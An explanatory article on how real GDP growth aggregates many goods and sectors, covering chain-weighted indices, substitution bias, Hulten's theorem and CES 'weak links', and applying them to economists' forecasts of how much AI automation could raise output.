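# Economic growth as a sum of many automated sectors: how to read exponential GDP trends in the age of AI

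## The steady growth trend and the terms needed to read it

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Higher prices can raise this value without any increase in output, as when a bakery sells the same number of loaves as last year but charges 5 per cent more for each. Statisticians therefore remove price changes and call the result real GDP. The official American version, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*, covers what labour and property located in the United States produce. Since every dollar spent on output is income to somebody, real GDP divided by population also serves as a measure of income per person.

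US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) combined official data from 1929 onward with Angus Maddison's estimates for earlier years. In 2009 dollars, GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly 17 times as much. The Great Depression cut GDP per person by almost 20 per cent in four years, yet by 1939 it was passing its old peak. Someone in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to the previous half century and extended it to 1987 would have missed that year's actual GDP per person by only about 5 per cent.

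The trend is not perfectly even. Growth averaged 1.76 per cent between 1870 and 1929, a doubling every 40 years, and 2.23 per cent between 1929 and 2007, a doubling every 31. It averaged 2.50 per cent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 per cent over the following two decades. "Steady" here means within about half a percentage point over periods of decades. The latest figure is consistent with the trend. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8 per cent above a year earlier.

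Charts of this record nearly always use a logarithmic, or ratio, scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiples. The step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. Constant percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line, whereas on an ordinary axis it curves upward and seems to be speeding up. An ordinary axis can also make slowing growth look steady. Timothy Taylor's *The Remarkable Persistence of Long Run U.S. Growth* (Conversable Economist, 2013) gives the example of an economy of size 100 that adds 1 every year. It plots as a straight line on an ordinary axis and reaches 300 after two centuries, but by then its growth rate has fallen from 1 per cent to a third of 1 per cent. An economy that kept growing at 1 per cent would reach 731 in the same time.

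Economists disagree about what the trend implies for artificial intelligence. Electric power, antibiotics, transistors, computers and the internet all spread during those 150 years, and growth stayed near 2 per cent throughout. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) drew the pessimistic lesson that each big idea may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next in the series, continuing the same trend for perhaps another 50 years.

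The 2 per cent growth line can also be read as a sum over many goods and tasks, some changing very fast and some hardly at all. The sum need not stay at 2 per cent if the parts or their weights change enough. Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that constant exponential growth is itself a recent anomaly. World growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot speed up again. Jones, who admits to a pessimistic bias after a career spent on the 2 per cent chart, still expects AI to change things profoundly within 25 years.

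### The parts of the total

Real growth is a weighted average. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes it for consumption goods as

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the yearly growth in the quantity of good i and sᵢ is its share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If a good takes 20 per cent of spending and its quantity rises by 1 per cent, it adds 0.2 per cent to the total. Real GDP follows the same logic, and statistical agencies keep updating the shares as they go (chain-weighting).

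Suppose people spend a tenth of their money on computing, which grows by 11 per cent a year, and the rest on things that grow by 1 per cent. The total grows by 2 per cent, although nothing in this economy grows at that rate. If computing's share of spending rises to 30 per cent, the total grows by 4 per cent. If the share falls to 5 per cent instead, the total grows by 1.5 per cent. The trend line bends in both cases, even though each sector keeps growing at the same rate as before.

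Economists also break growth down by input. An economy can produce more because it has more machines and buildings, because people work longer or have better skills, or because it gets more out of the same capital and labour. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is what remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. It therefore includes better technology along with everything else the input measures miss, and Jones repeats an old name for it, the "measure of our ignorance". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the output of private nonfarm businesses grew by 2.6 per cent in 2025. Capital input grew by 2.7 per cent and labour input by 1.1 per cent, a weighted average of 1.7 per cent, which left TFP growth of 0.8 per cent (the figures are rounded).

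That combined 1.7 per cent is a weighted average too, with shares of income as the weights. The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. The Bureau's rounded numbers imply a capital share of roughly 38 per cent, close to the 38.2 per cent at which Jones (2026) starts his projections in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

Trammell and Korinek list a roughly constant labour share and constant growth among the regularities on which economists built growth theory. A path with both is called balanced growth. The labour share has been less stable than the growth rate. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, puts it at 54.1 per cent of nonfarm business output in early 2026, down from 65 per cent in the early 1950s. Levels differ between sources, partly because they treat the self-employed differently, so the direction is more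 informative than the exact number.

Tasks are the separate pieces of work that production requires, a finer division than goods or sectors. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) think of a task as something people have always had to do somehow. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-equipped tractor. Automation is the switch of a task from labour to capital, which includes software. In their model, a firm makes the switch when capital becomes the cheaper way to do the task. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten forms in that time, or $3 per form. Software that costs $6 an hour and processes two forms an hour also costs $3 per form. If it can process three, the cost falls to $2 per form and the firm automates.

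### How tasks combine into output

Within a single task, then, a machine can stand in for a worker. Across tasks the matter is different, because a farm that threshes twice as fast does not thereby need less sowing. Economists describe how far one task can make up for another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

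Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers swap one task for another. When a task's relative price falls by 1 per cent, buyers use σ per cent more of it relative to the others, so at σ = 0.5 they use only half a per cent more.

Two tasks with equal weights are enough to see what σ does. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(½/Y₁ + ½/Y₂). At σ = 2 it becomes Y = (½√Y₁ + ½√Y₂)². At exactly σ = 1 the exponents break down, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches Y = √(Y₁Y₂), known as the Cobb-Douglas case. Hold the second task at 1 and let the first one vary:

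| Amount of the first task | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Infinite | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

With σ = 0.5, output never exceeds 2, because the first task's term in the formula, ½/Y₁, can't fall below zero and the second task's term stays at ½. Output also has a ceiling for every other σ below 1, because the exponent on each task is then negative. At σ = 1 and above there is no ceiling. The top row shows that without the first task, production stops at σ = 1 but continues with the second task alone at σ = 2.

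Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1. Every task is then essential, and the scarce ones limit total output however abundant the others become. In the version of the formula without weights, output cannot exceed the amount of the scarcest task. The ceiling of 2 in the table comes only from the choice of units. The standard example is computing. Jones observes that a desktop machine today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. This is because a person must still decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer does the inversion very quickly.

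The three columns hardly differ when the first task doubles, but they differ enormously when it grows a hundredfold. So σ matters little when predicting the effect of an AI tool that makes programmers twice as productive, but a great deal if code becomes practically free.

Much of the evidence cited for σ, the elasticity between tasks, measures the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole instead. Trammell and Korinek put this broader elasticity at no more than 1 today, and Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. The two differ because firms automate more tasks when wages rise relative to the cost of machines, which makes capital and labour more interchangeable over time than the tasks themselves are. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question about AI is whether it will make capital so close a substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own.

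### Levels and growth rates

Growth rates are hard to judge by feel. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise starting from the level instead: decide how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the yearly rate that this implies. If income is X times as high after T years, the constant rate that gets it there is

g = X^(1/T) − 1

Income doubles in 15 years if it grows by 4.7 per cent a year. At 16.6 per cent a year, it rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. At the usual 2 per cent, people become about 35 per cent richer in 15 years, while at 30 per cent, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, they become about 51 times as rich.

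Growth is also unlikely to jump to its new rate overnight, and if it starts slowly, it has to be faster in later years. If growth climbs evenly from 2 per cent, it has to reach about 7.5 per cent by the fifteenth year for income to double on schedule. The economists Moll and Imas use this arithmetic to argue against forecasts of double-digit growth. It shows how bold such forecasts are, but not that they are wrong. Moll and Imas themselves say that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth to single digits, and they argue against an early explosion on other grounds.

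A technology can raise the level of output once (a level effect), or it can raise the rate at which output grows from then on (a growth effect). Jones asks what would happen if the United States had infinite software today. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, and with weak links the country would be 2 per cent richer, which is one ordinary year's growth. If the gain took ten years to arrive, annual growth would be about 0.2 percentage points higher for those ten years and then go back to its old rate. On a logarithmic chart, a level effect moves the line up to a new path parallel to the old one, whereas a growth effect makes the line steeper.

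The two are easy to confuse while they are happening. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium on the website of the economist Tom Cunningham, includes a forecast with both. In it, AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, and since they account for about 60 per cent of the wage bill, output rises by 18 per cent over ten years. Separately, faster innovation permanently raises yearly growth by 1 percentage point.

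Against a 2 per cent trend, the one-off gain of 18 per cent adds about 1.7 points a year for a decade, so growth runs near 3.7 per cent and then drops back to 2. The permanent extra point raises growth only to 3 per cent and leaves income just 10 per cent above trend after ten years, so the temporary effect would look like the bigger change in the first decade of data. The permanent effect catches up after about 17 years. After 50 years, it has raised income 63 per cent above trend, and the gap is still widening.

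The United States had an episode of this kind. Between 1995 and 2001, during the dot-com boom, income per person grew by 2.55 per cent a year, faster than in the long expansion after 1950. Over the next six years it grew by 1.72 per cent a year. The average from 1995 to 2007 was 2.13 per cent.

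## How real GDP growth adds up the growth of many goods

Because real GDP growth is a spending-weighted average, each good adds its share of spending times the growth of its quantity. Take an economy that buys only computers, other goods and services:

| | Share of spending | Growth of quantity | Added to total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 3% | 30% | 0.90 points |
| Other goods | 27% | 3% | 0.81 points |
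| Services | 70% | 1% | 0.70 points |
| Total | 100% | | 2.41% |

Computers make up 3 per cent of spending but account for more than a third of GDP growth. If their growth rate doubles to 60 per cent a year, they add another 0.9 percentage points, and GDP growth rises to about 3.3 per cent. GDP growth would rise by the same amount if growth in services increased from 1 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

To see where the shares come from, suppose people spend $100 in the first year, $3 of it on computers. At unchanged prices, 30 per cent more computers are worth an extra $0.90, which is 0.9 per cent of everything people bought. In symbols, with p for a good's price and q for its quantity,

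extra output ÷ total output = pΔq ÷ Σpq = (pq ÷ Σpq) × (Δq ÷ q)

The last two factors are the good's share of spending and the growth of its quantity.

Growth in quantity differs from growth in spending. If computers become 25 per cent cheaper and people buy 30 per cent more of them, spending on computers falls by 2.5 per cent. Computers still add about 0.9 percentage points to real growth that year, but their weight is slightly smaller at the start of the next.

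Growth in actual quarters is just as uneven across goods as in the example. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports the first official estimates for the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4 per cent, software investment by 9.6 per cent and consumer spending by 3.8 per cent, while home building shrank by 3.3 per cent. Total GDP grew by 3.4 per cent. GDP covers only domestic production, so imports are subtracted, and a surge in imported chips offset part of the investment boom.

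These are annual rates, which show how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Within the quarter itself, computer investment rose by about 8 per cent. A month later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) raised its estimate of total growth to 4.3 per cent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The revision amounts to only about 0.2 per cent of the quarter's output.

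### How statisticians compute the growth rate

For most goods, a statistical office calculates quantity by dividing the money people spent by a price index, rather than by counting units. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), $14 of spending at a price index of 112 becomes a quantity of $12.50 in the prices of the reference year, when the index was 100.

The price index also has to account for quality. If a new computer does twice as much as the old model for the same money, statisticians treat its price as having halved and its quantity as having doubled. They can estimate such changes with the hedonic method, which uses regression to work out how much buyers pay for features such as memory or speed. Growth of 30 per cent in computer output can therefore mean better machines as well as more of them.

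The next step is to combine the quantities, and here the choice of prices matters. BEA illustrates it with fruit:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 at $0.20 | 20 at $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 at $0.10 | 20 at $0.20 |
| Total spending | $5.00 | $9.00 |

A Laspeyres index values the fruit of both years at year 1 prices. The total rises from $5.00 to $6.00, so output grew by 20 per cent. The share formula gives exactly the same result. Apples had 40 per cent of spending and grew by 100 per cent, which added 40 percentage points, while oranges had 60 per cent and shrank by a third, which subtracted 20. A Paasche index uses year 2 prices instead, and the total rises from $8.50 to $9.00, or 5.9 per cent.

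Neither set of prices has a better claim than the other, so BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, known as the Fisher index after the economist Irving Fisher:

√(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127

Fruit output therefore grew by 12.7 per cent. The share formula gives nearly the same figure if it uses the average of each good's shares in the two years. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, recommends this version, the Törnqvist index, as a simple approximation to BEA's own method. The exact index averages logarithmic growth rates, which are nearly the same as percentages when changes are small, as they are in an ordinary year. It also gives 12.7 per cent for the fruit.

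BEA repeats the calculation for every pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together, which is the "chain" in "chain-weighting". If output grows by 2, 3 and 1 per cent in successive years, an index that starts at 100 rises to 102, then 105.06, then 106.11. To express the index in dollars, BEA scales it to equal actual spending in a reference year (2017 in its 2023 handbook). Choosing a different reference year rescales the whole series without changing any growth rates.

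So the level of real GDP is derived from its growth rates, as Horii stresses in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023). An exponential curve for real GDP per person means only that the yearly average growth rate across goods has fluctuated around the same positive number. Each average covers the goods of its time at the prices of that time, so the output of any particular good need not have grown exponentially.

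A practical drawback of chaining is that the parts no longer add up to the total. Whelan describes the mistake of subtracting real computer output from real GDP, using data in 1992 dollars. Real GDP grew by 3.8 per cent a year in 1996–98, but the remainder after the subtraction grew by only 2.1 per cent a year, which wrongly suggests that computers produced nearly half of all growth. The subtraction values the computers of 1998 at their much higher prices of 1992, whereas chained GDP does not.

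The sound way to remove a sector is through its share:

growth of the rest = (total growth − share × sector growth) ÷ (1 − share)

In the economy at the start of this section, growth without computers is (2.41 − 0.90) ÷ 0.97, or 1.56 per cent.

### Why the United States gave up fixed prices

Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which had the advantage that the components of real GDP added up to the total. This worked tolerably while relative prices changed slowly, but computer prices were falling quickly. Steindel (1995), in *Chain-Weighting*, reports that they fell by an average of 11 per cent a year between 1985 and 1995, while the quantity bought grew by 20.9 per cent a year.

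Steindel, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, shows the effect in an economy that makes only potato chips and computers. From 1977 to 1992, chip production rises from 10,000 bags to 13,000, and the price of a bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Every five years, computer production doubles and the price of a computer halves, so production rises from one computer to eight and the price falls from $10,000 to $1,250.

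| Growth of total output | At 1977 prices | At 1992 prices | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | 40.0% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| 1982–87 | 52.4% | 14.6% | 27.2% |
| 1987–92 | 65.6% | 18.1% | 23.3% |
| All 15 years | 253.3% | 53.1% | 107.8% |

Total output of the same chips and computers grows by 253 per cent at 1977 prices but by 53 per cent at 1992 prices. At 1977 prices, each of the eight computers made in 1992 counts as $10,000 of output, though it sold for $1,250. The only computer made in 1977 sold for $10,000 but counts as $1,250 at 1992 prices. The chained column, which Steindel simplifies by averaging over five-year steps, uses prices close to what people paid at the time.

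Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the method. Growth speeds up at either set of fixed prices, because computers become an ever larger part of output valued at those prices. Chained growth slows down because, although computer output doubles every five years throughout, computers' share of actual spending falls from 33 per cent to 18 per cent as spending on chips rises.

In *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, Landefeld and Parker call this problem substitution bias. Buyers shift toward goods that are getting cheaper, so the fastest-growing goods tend to be those whose relative prices are falling. Old prices therefore give these goods too much weight, while later prices give them too little. The Korean War buildup was one exception. Government purchases grew quickly but later became relatively expensive, so later prices overstated growth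 in those years.

The bias was very large for the US economy of the 1990s. Whelan calculated growth in 1998 with four different base years and got 4.5 per cent at 1995 prices, 6.5 per cent at 1990 prices, 18.8 per cent at 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent at 1970 prices.

BEA had tried to limit the distortion from outdated prices by moving the base year forward about every five years, but each move changed the growth rates for past years. Steindel notes that the switch from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered estimated annual growth for 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Under chaining, the growth rate for an old year changes only if better data for that year become available.

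Some economists objected in 1995 that the new method would lower measured growth and so hide a boom in high technology. Steindel replied that moving the base year to 1992 would have lowered it too. He also argued for using current prices, with the example of a factory that can make either widgets or computers with the same labour and materials, at a time when both sell for the same price. If the factory switches from widgets to computers, the value of its output stays the same. But at the prices of an earlier year, when computers were more expensive, the switch would count as growth.

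### Does real GDP miss technological revolutions?

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He asked why US real GDP has grown only roughly sixfold since 1960, even though an ordinary desk now holds a laptop and a smartphone. In 1960, equivalent devices would have cost many times a normal yearly income, if anyone could have built them.

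His answer was that statisticians value past and present output at recent prices. He imagined an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, all priced at $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people use 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises 36 per cent, from $3.30 to $4.50. As brass gets cheaper, its growth counts for less, and apples make up most of the total.

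Wentworth concluded from this that the GDP curve would look smooth even after a sudden leap, because statisticians would recalculate it at the prices that prevailed after the leap. Whatever AI had not made cheap would then dominate the total. His argument challenges forecasters who cite the smooth curve as evidence that AI, too, will change the world gradually.

The argument is accurate for GDP measured at fixed recent prices, which is close to what BEA did before 1996. With chain-weighting, by contrast, the Fisher index for apples and brass is √(3 × 1.36), so output roughly doubles. Wentworth knew that BEA had switched to chaining but thought the lesson would be much the same, and he believed that most other places still used fixed prices. International guidance, at least, favors chaining. The IMF (International Monetary Fund) ranks chained Fisher indices first and accepts chained Laspeyres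 indices as an alternative.

The methods differ much more over longer periods. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* describes an economy that always spends half its money on computers. Computer output grows by 10 per cent a year, and nothing else grows. After 50 years, the economy produces 117 times as many computers, and their price relative to everything else has fallen to 1/117 of what it was. Total output only doubles when measured at the final year's prices, as Wentworth's argument implies, but grows 59-fold at the first year's prices. Chained output grows by about 5 per cent every year and ends up nearly 11 times as high.

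A good's share of spending determines its weight, and a falling price doesn't always reduce that share. Steindel's figures for 1985–95 imply that Americans' dollar spending on computers rose by roughly 7.5 per cent a year while prices fell by 11 per cent. Whether a cheaper good gains or loses share depends on how much more of it people buy, which a later section covers.

Another reply to Wentworth is that a falling weight is often correct. A price measures what one more unit is worth to a buyer. The few transistors available in 1960 went to the most valuable uses, such as bank mainframes, while many of today's store holiday photographs. Fixed prices would value transistors in both uses equally, too high for the photographs if the prices are from 1960 and too low for the mainframes if they are current. Chaining in small steps instead moves down the demand curve, counting early units at the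 high prices people paid for them and later units at lower prices.

For this procedure to measure welfare exactly, Trammell states, everybody must have the same tastes, and those tastes must be homothetic, meaning that a person with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. Each good's contribution in the share formula then equals what the extra output is worth to buyers. If prices and quantities are also tracked continuously, the yearly gains add up to a consistent index of how well off people are, however far any single price has fallen.

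Real people don't meet these conditions, since the rich spend a smaller fraction of their money on food than the poor do. Trammell argues that real GDP then has no necessary relationship to welfare. He accepts that within a country, decades with higher GDP are usually more prosperous. But of two possible futures, the one with slower GDP growth may be better, for instance because people invent more new goods in it. His argument supports part of Wentworth's point, for a different reason. The sixfold rise since 1960 compounds the gains of about sixty separate years, each at its own prices, and doesn't measure how many times better life has become.

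They disagree about what would be more useful. Wentworth suggested valuing today's output at 1960 prices, at least as a guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, though he accepted that this wouldn't measure well-being. Trammell rejects a return to base-year weights. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output valued at the old price of juice would grow enormously, even though the only change would be that people near a beach could drink free juice. Trammell tentatively allows that ordinary chained growth might be a fair proxy for how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people divide their attention roughly as they divide their spending.

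Wentworth's warning about smoothness holds in a narrower form. Suppose a good with a constant 3 per cent share of spending becomes ten times as abundant while everything else stays the same. If the change is spread over ten years, it adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to chained growth, which is easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation. If it happens within one year, the Fisher index rises by a conspicuous 14 per cent. For a good with a 0.1 per cent share, the same one-year increase adds only about half a percentage point.

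The smooth GDP record is therefore decent evidence that nothing with a large share of spending has ever suddenly become abundant. It is very weak evidence about technologies that people spend little on, either because they are new or because they have already become cheap. An AI system could improve a thousandfold in such a sector and barely change total GDP. If AI suddenly multiplied the output of something people spend a lot on, chained GDP would jump that year, and later price changes would not erase the jump.

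## What automating one sector adds to output

The share formula adds up growth that has already happened. To predict what a new technology will add, economists usually start with the productivity of the sector that adopts it. A more productive sector may make more of its product, release workers to other sectors, or sell more cheaply to firms that use the product as an input. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, for small improvements, one number per sector covers all of this. If a sector gets 1 per cent more output from the same inputs, the whole economy's TFP rises by 1 per cent times the sector's sales divided by GDP. With several sectors improving at once,

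growth of total TFP = λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … + λₙaₙ

where aᵢ is the productivity growth of sector i and λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP, which economists call its Domar weight. For example, US electricity producers have sales of roughly 4 per cent of GDP, according to Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. If they became 1 per cent more productive, total TFP would rise by 0.04 per cent.

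Domar weights can add up to more than 1, because sales include what firms sell to each other while GDP counts only final output. Suppose a mill sells $40 of flour to a bakery, which sells $100 of bread to households. GDP is $100, so the weights are 0.4 for the mill and 1 for the bakery. If both become 1 per cent more productive, bread output rises by 1.4 per cent. The bakery gets 1 per cent more bread from the same inputs, and the extra flour adds another 0.4 per cent.

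The theorem requires an efficient economy, which in practice means perfect competition. Every firm takes prices as given, and every buyer of a good values one more unit of it equally. Moving a few workers between uses then leaves total output unchanged, because the loss in one use equals the gain in the other. A sector's sales are therefore enough to estimate how a small improvement there affects output, without knowing how the economy reorganises afterwards.

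Real economies depart from this ideal. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that market power and taxes create a gap between what a good costs to make and what buyers pay for it, so moving resources between firms can itself raise or lower total output. The theorem also assumes that production adjusts smoothly, without firms appearing or disappearing. In Belgian data, Baqaee and his co-authors found that manufacturers' unit costs fell by around 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent of suppliers they gained, whereas under perfect competition the effect would be zero. By their estimate, turnover among suppliers can account for around half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018.

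### Why the theorem fails for large changes

Even in a perfectly competitive economy, Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because a large change also alters the weights, which are each sector's sales relative to GDP. Walmart and US electricity producers have about the same weight, so the theorem implies that a 50 per cent loss of productivity in either would reduce output equally. Baqaee and Farhi reject this because shoppers can go to another store, whereas nearly every business needs power.

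Baqaee and Farhi's main historical case is oil in the 1970s. Oil sales rose from about 2 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 per cent in 1980, as embargoes and the Iranian Revolution cut supply and drove up prices. A given percentage loss of oil productivity would therefore have reduced world output about four times as much in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the decade's oil shocks reduced world output by 0.23 per cent if oil's weight (its sales as a share of GDP) is held fixed, and by 0.61 per cent if the weight is allowed to rise. Their correction amounts to using the average of the weight before and after the shock, much as the Törnqvist index averages a good's shares in two years.

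The correction has the opposite sign for improvements. When sectors are complements (σ below 1), a sector's weight falls as it becomes much more productive, so each further improvement adds less. Baqaee and Farhi find that sectors are typically complements, while firms within a sector tend to be substitutes. A software company that doubles its productivity can increase its weight by taking customers from its rivals, but the software industry as a whole cannot gain weight as easily.

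The size of the error depends on the size of the change. Take a group of tasks that earns a third of all income, and hold the amount of every other task fixed. Hulten's theorem with a constant weight is exact at σ = 1, so the two columns below compare it with σ = 0.5:

| Output of the improved third | Gain in total output, constant weight | Gain in total output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 3.2% | 3.1% |
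| Doubled | 26% | 20% |
| 10 times as high | 115% | 43% |
| 100 times as high | 364% | 49% |
| Infinite | Infinite | 50% |

For a 10 per cent improvement the columns are nearly the same, and even for a doubling the theorem is a reasonable approximation, but at a hundredfold improvement it is off by a factor of seven. In the last column, a tenfold improvement already gives 43 of the possible 50 percentage points. At this σ, then, even if AI made these tasks a million times as productive instead of ten times, output would gain at most 7 more points.

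### The limit of infinite productivity

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the bottom row, which needs only the tasks' share of income and σ. They sort all tasks into two groups, one that machines will do with infinite productivity and one that stays as it is. With the CES function from the first section,

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

In competitive markets, each group's share of income equals its share of the right-hand side. If the first group earns the share s, the second term is therefore 1 − s of the total:

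α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ)

Now let Y₁ go to infinity. With σ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and only the second remains:

Yₙₑw^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the factor by which output rises:

Yₙₑw ÷ Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For two equal tasks at σ = 0.5, s is one half and the factor is 2, which is the ceiling in the first section's table. When s is small, the gain is close to s × σ/(1−σ), which equals s at σ = 0.5. This is why Jones could say that infinite software would make the United States about 2 per cent richer.

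Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that AI does half of labour's work with infinite productivity, so s = 1/3.

| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
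| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 3,744% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18 per cent for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19.)

The gain from automating software is modest over most of the plausible range of σ, because software is a small share of the economy. For cognitive work, the gain depends almost entirely on σ. Making cognitive work, a third of the economy, infinitely productive would raise output by as much as about nine years of ordinary 2 per cent growth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

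Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They treat the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as an upper limit for σ, and cite a survey of such estimates with a mean of 0.3 and another study that finds 0.5 to 0.7. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) choose 0.5, based on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones co-wrote both papers in the same year, and their values of σ imply gains of 19 and 50 per cent respectively.

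Computers provide some indirect evidence that σ is below 1. Their share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 per cent while computing power kept multiplying. Complements would produce such a decline, but the earlier rise shows that the share also depends on how many new uses people find for computers, so we cannot infer the value of σ from the decline alone.

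More fundamentally, the formula holds only if σ stays constant as cognitive work grows to infinity. Nobody has observed an economy with a hundred times as much cognitive work and the same amount of everything else. Estimates of σ from ordinary changes in wages and prices are a reasonable guide to what happens when cognitive work doubles, but a poor guide to a hundredfold increase. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the weak-links assumption.

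The formula also holds the amount of every other task fixed, although workers displaced from cognitive tasks could do other work instead of sitting idle. Baqaee and Farhi's equation for an economy in which labour moves freely between all uses implies an exponent of 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, this raises the gain from infinite cognitive work from 50 to 125 per cent.

That figure is too high here because it is calculated as if everything in the economy were labour that can switch tasks. If machines and buildings stay where they are and only the displaced workers move, they double the labour available for the remaining human tasks, and output rises by 100 per cent. Some displaced workers would be poor at those tasks, so the true gain at this σ probably lies between 50 and 100 per cent, with a higher gain more likely after people have had years to retrain. Jones and Tonetti present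 the formula as a simple introduction to a fuller model, and it is best read as the gain from infinite productivity before anyone changes jobs.

### One formula, two ten-year estimates

Forecasts for the next decade concern smaller changes, so economists can return to Hulten's theorem. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu argues that as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, its effect on total productivity depends on the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each. In practice the calculation has four factors:

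TFP gain = exposed tasks × part worth automating × labour cost saving × labour share

The first factor is the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, and the second is the fraction of those for which using AI pays. The labour share enters because the savings apply only to the labour cost of a task. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two side by side:

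| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Part worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply to about 10 (3 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07).

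The estimates differ most in exposure, because researchers define it differently. Acemoglu's 20 per cent is based on a study of which tasks a language model could make substantially faster. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study of the abilities that jobs require, which found that about 60 per cent of US work is exposed. That figure is a share of work rather than GDP, and they assume that the two shares are similar. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) treats a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

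For the second input, Acemoglu relies on research into computer vision, which found that at current costs AI would pay for itself in only 23 per cent of the suitable tasks. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping this figure for ten years means assuming that AI doesn't get cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by 22 per cent a year, and the computer-vision researchers project that at that pace the share would reach about 50 per cent within a decade. If costs halved every year, it would be about 80 per cent.

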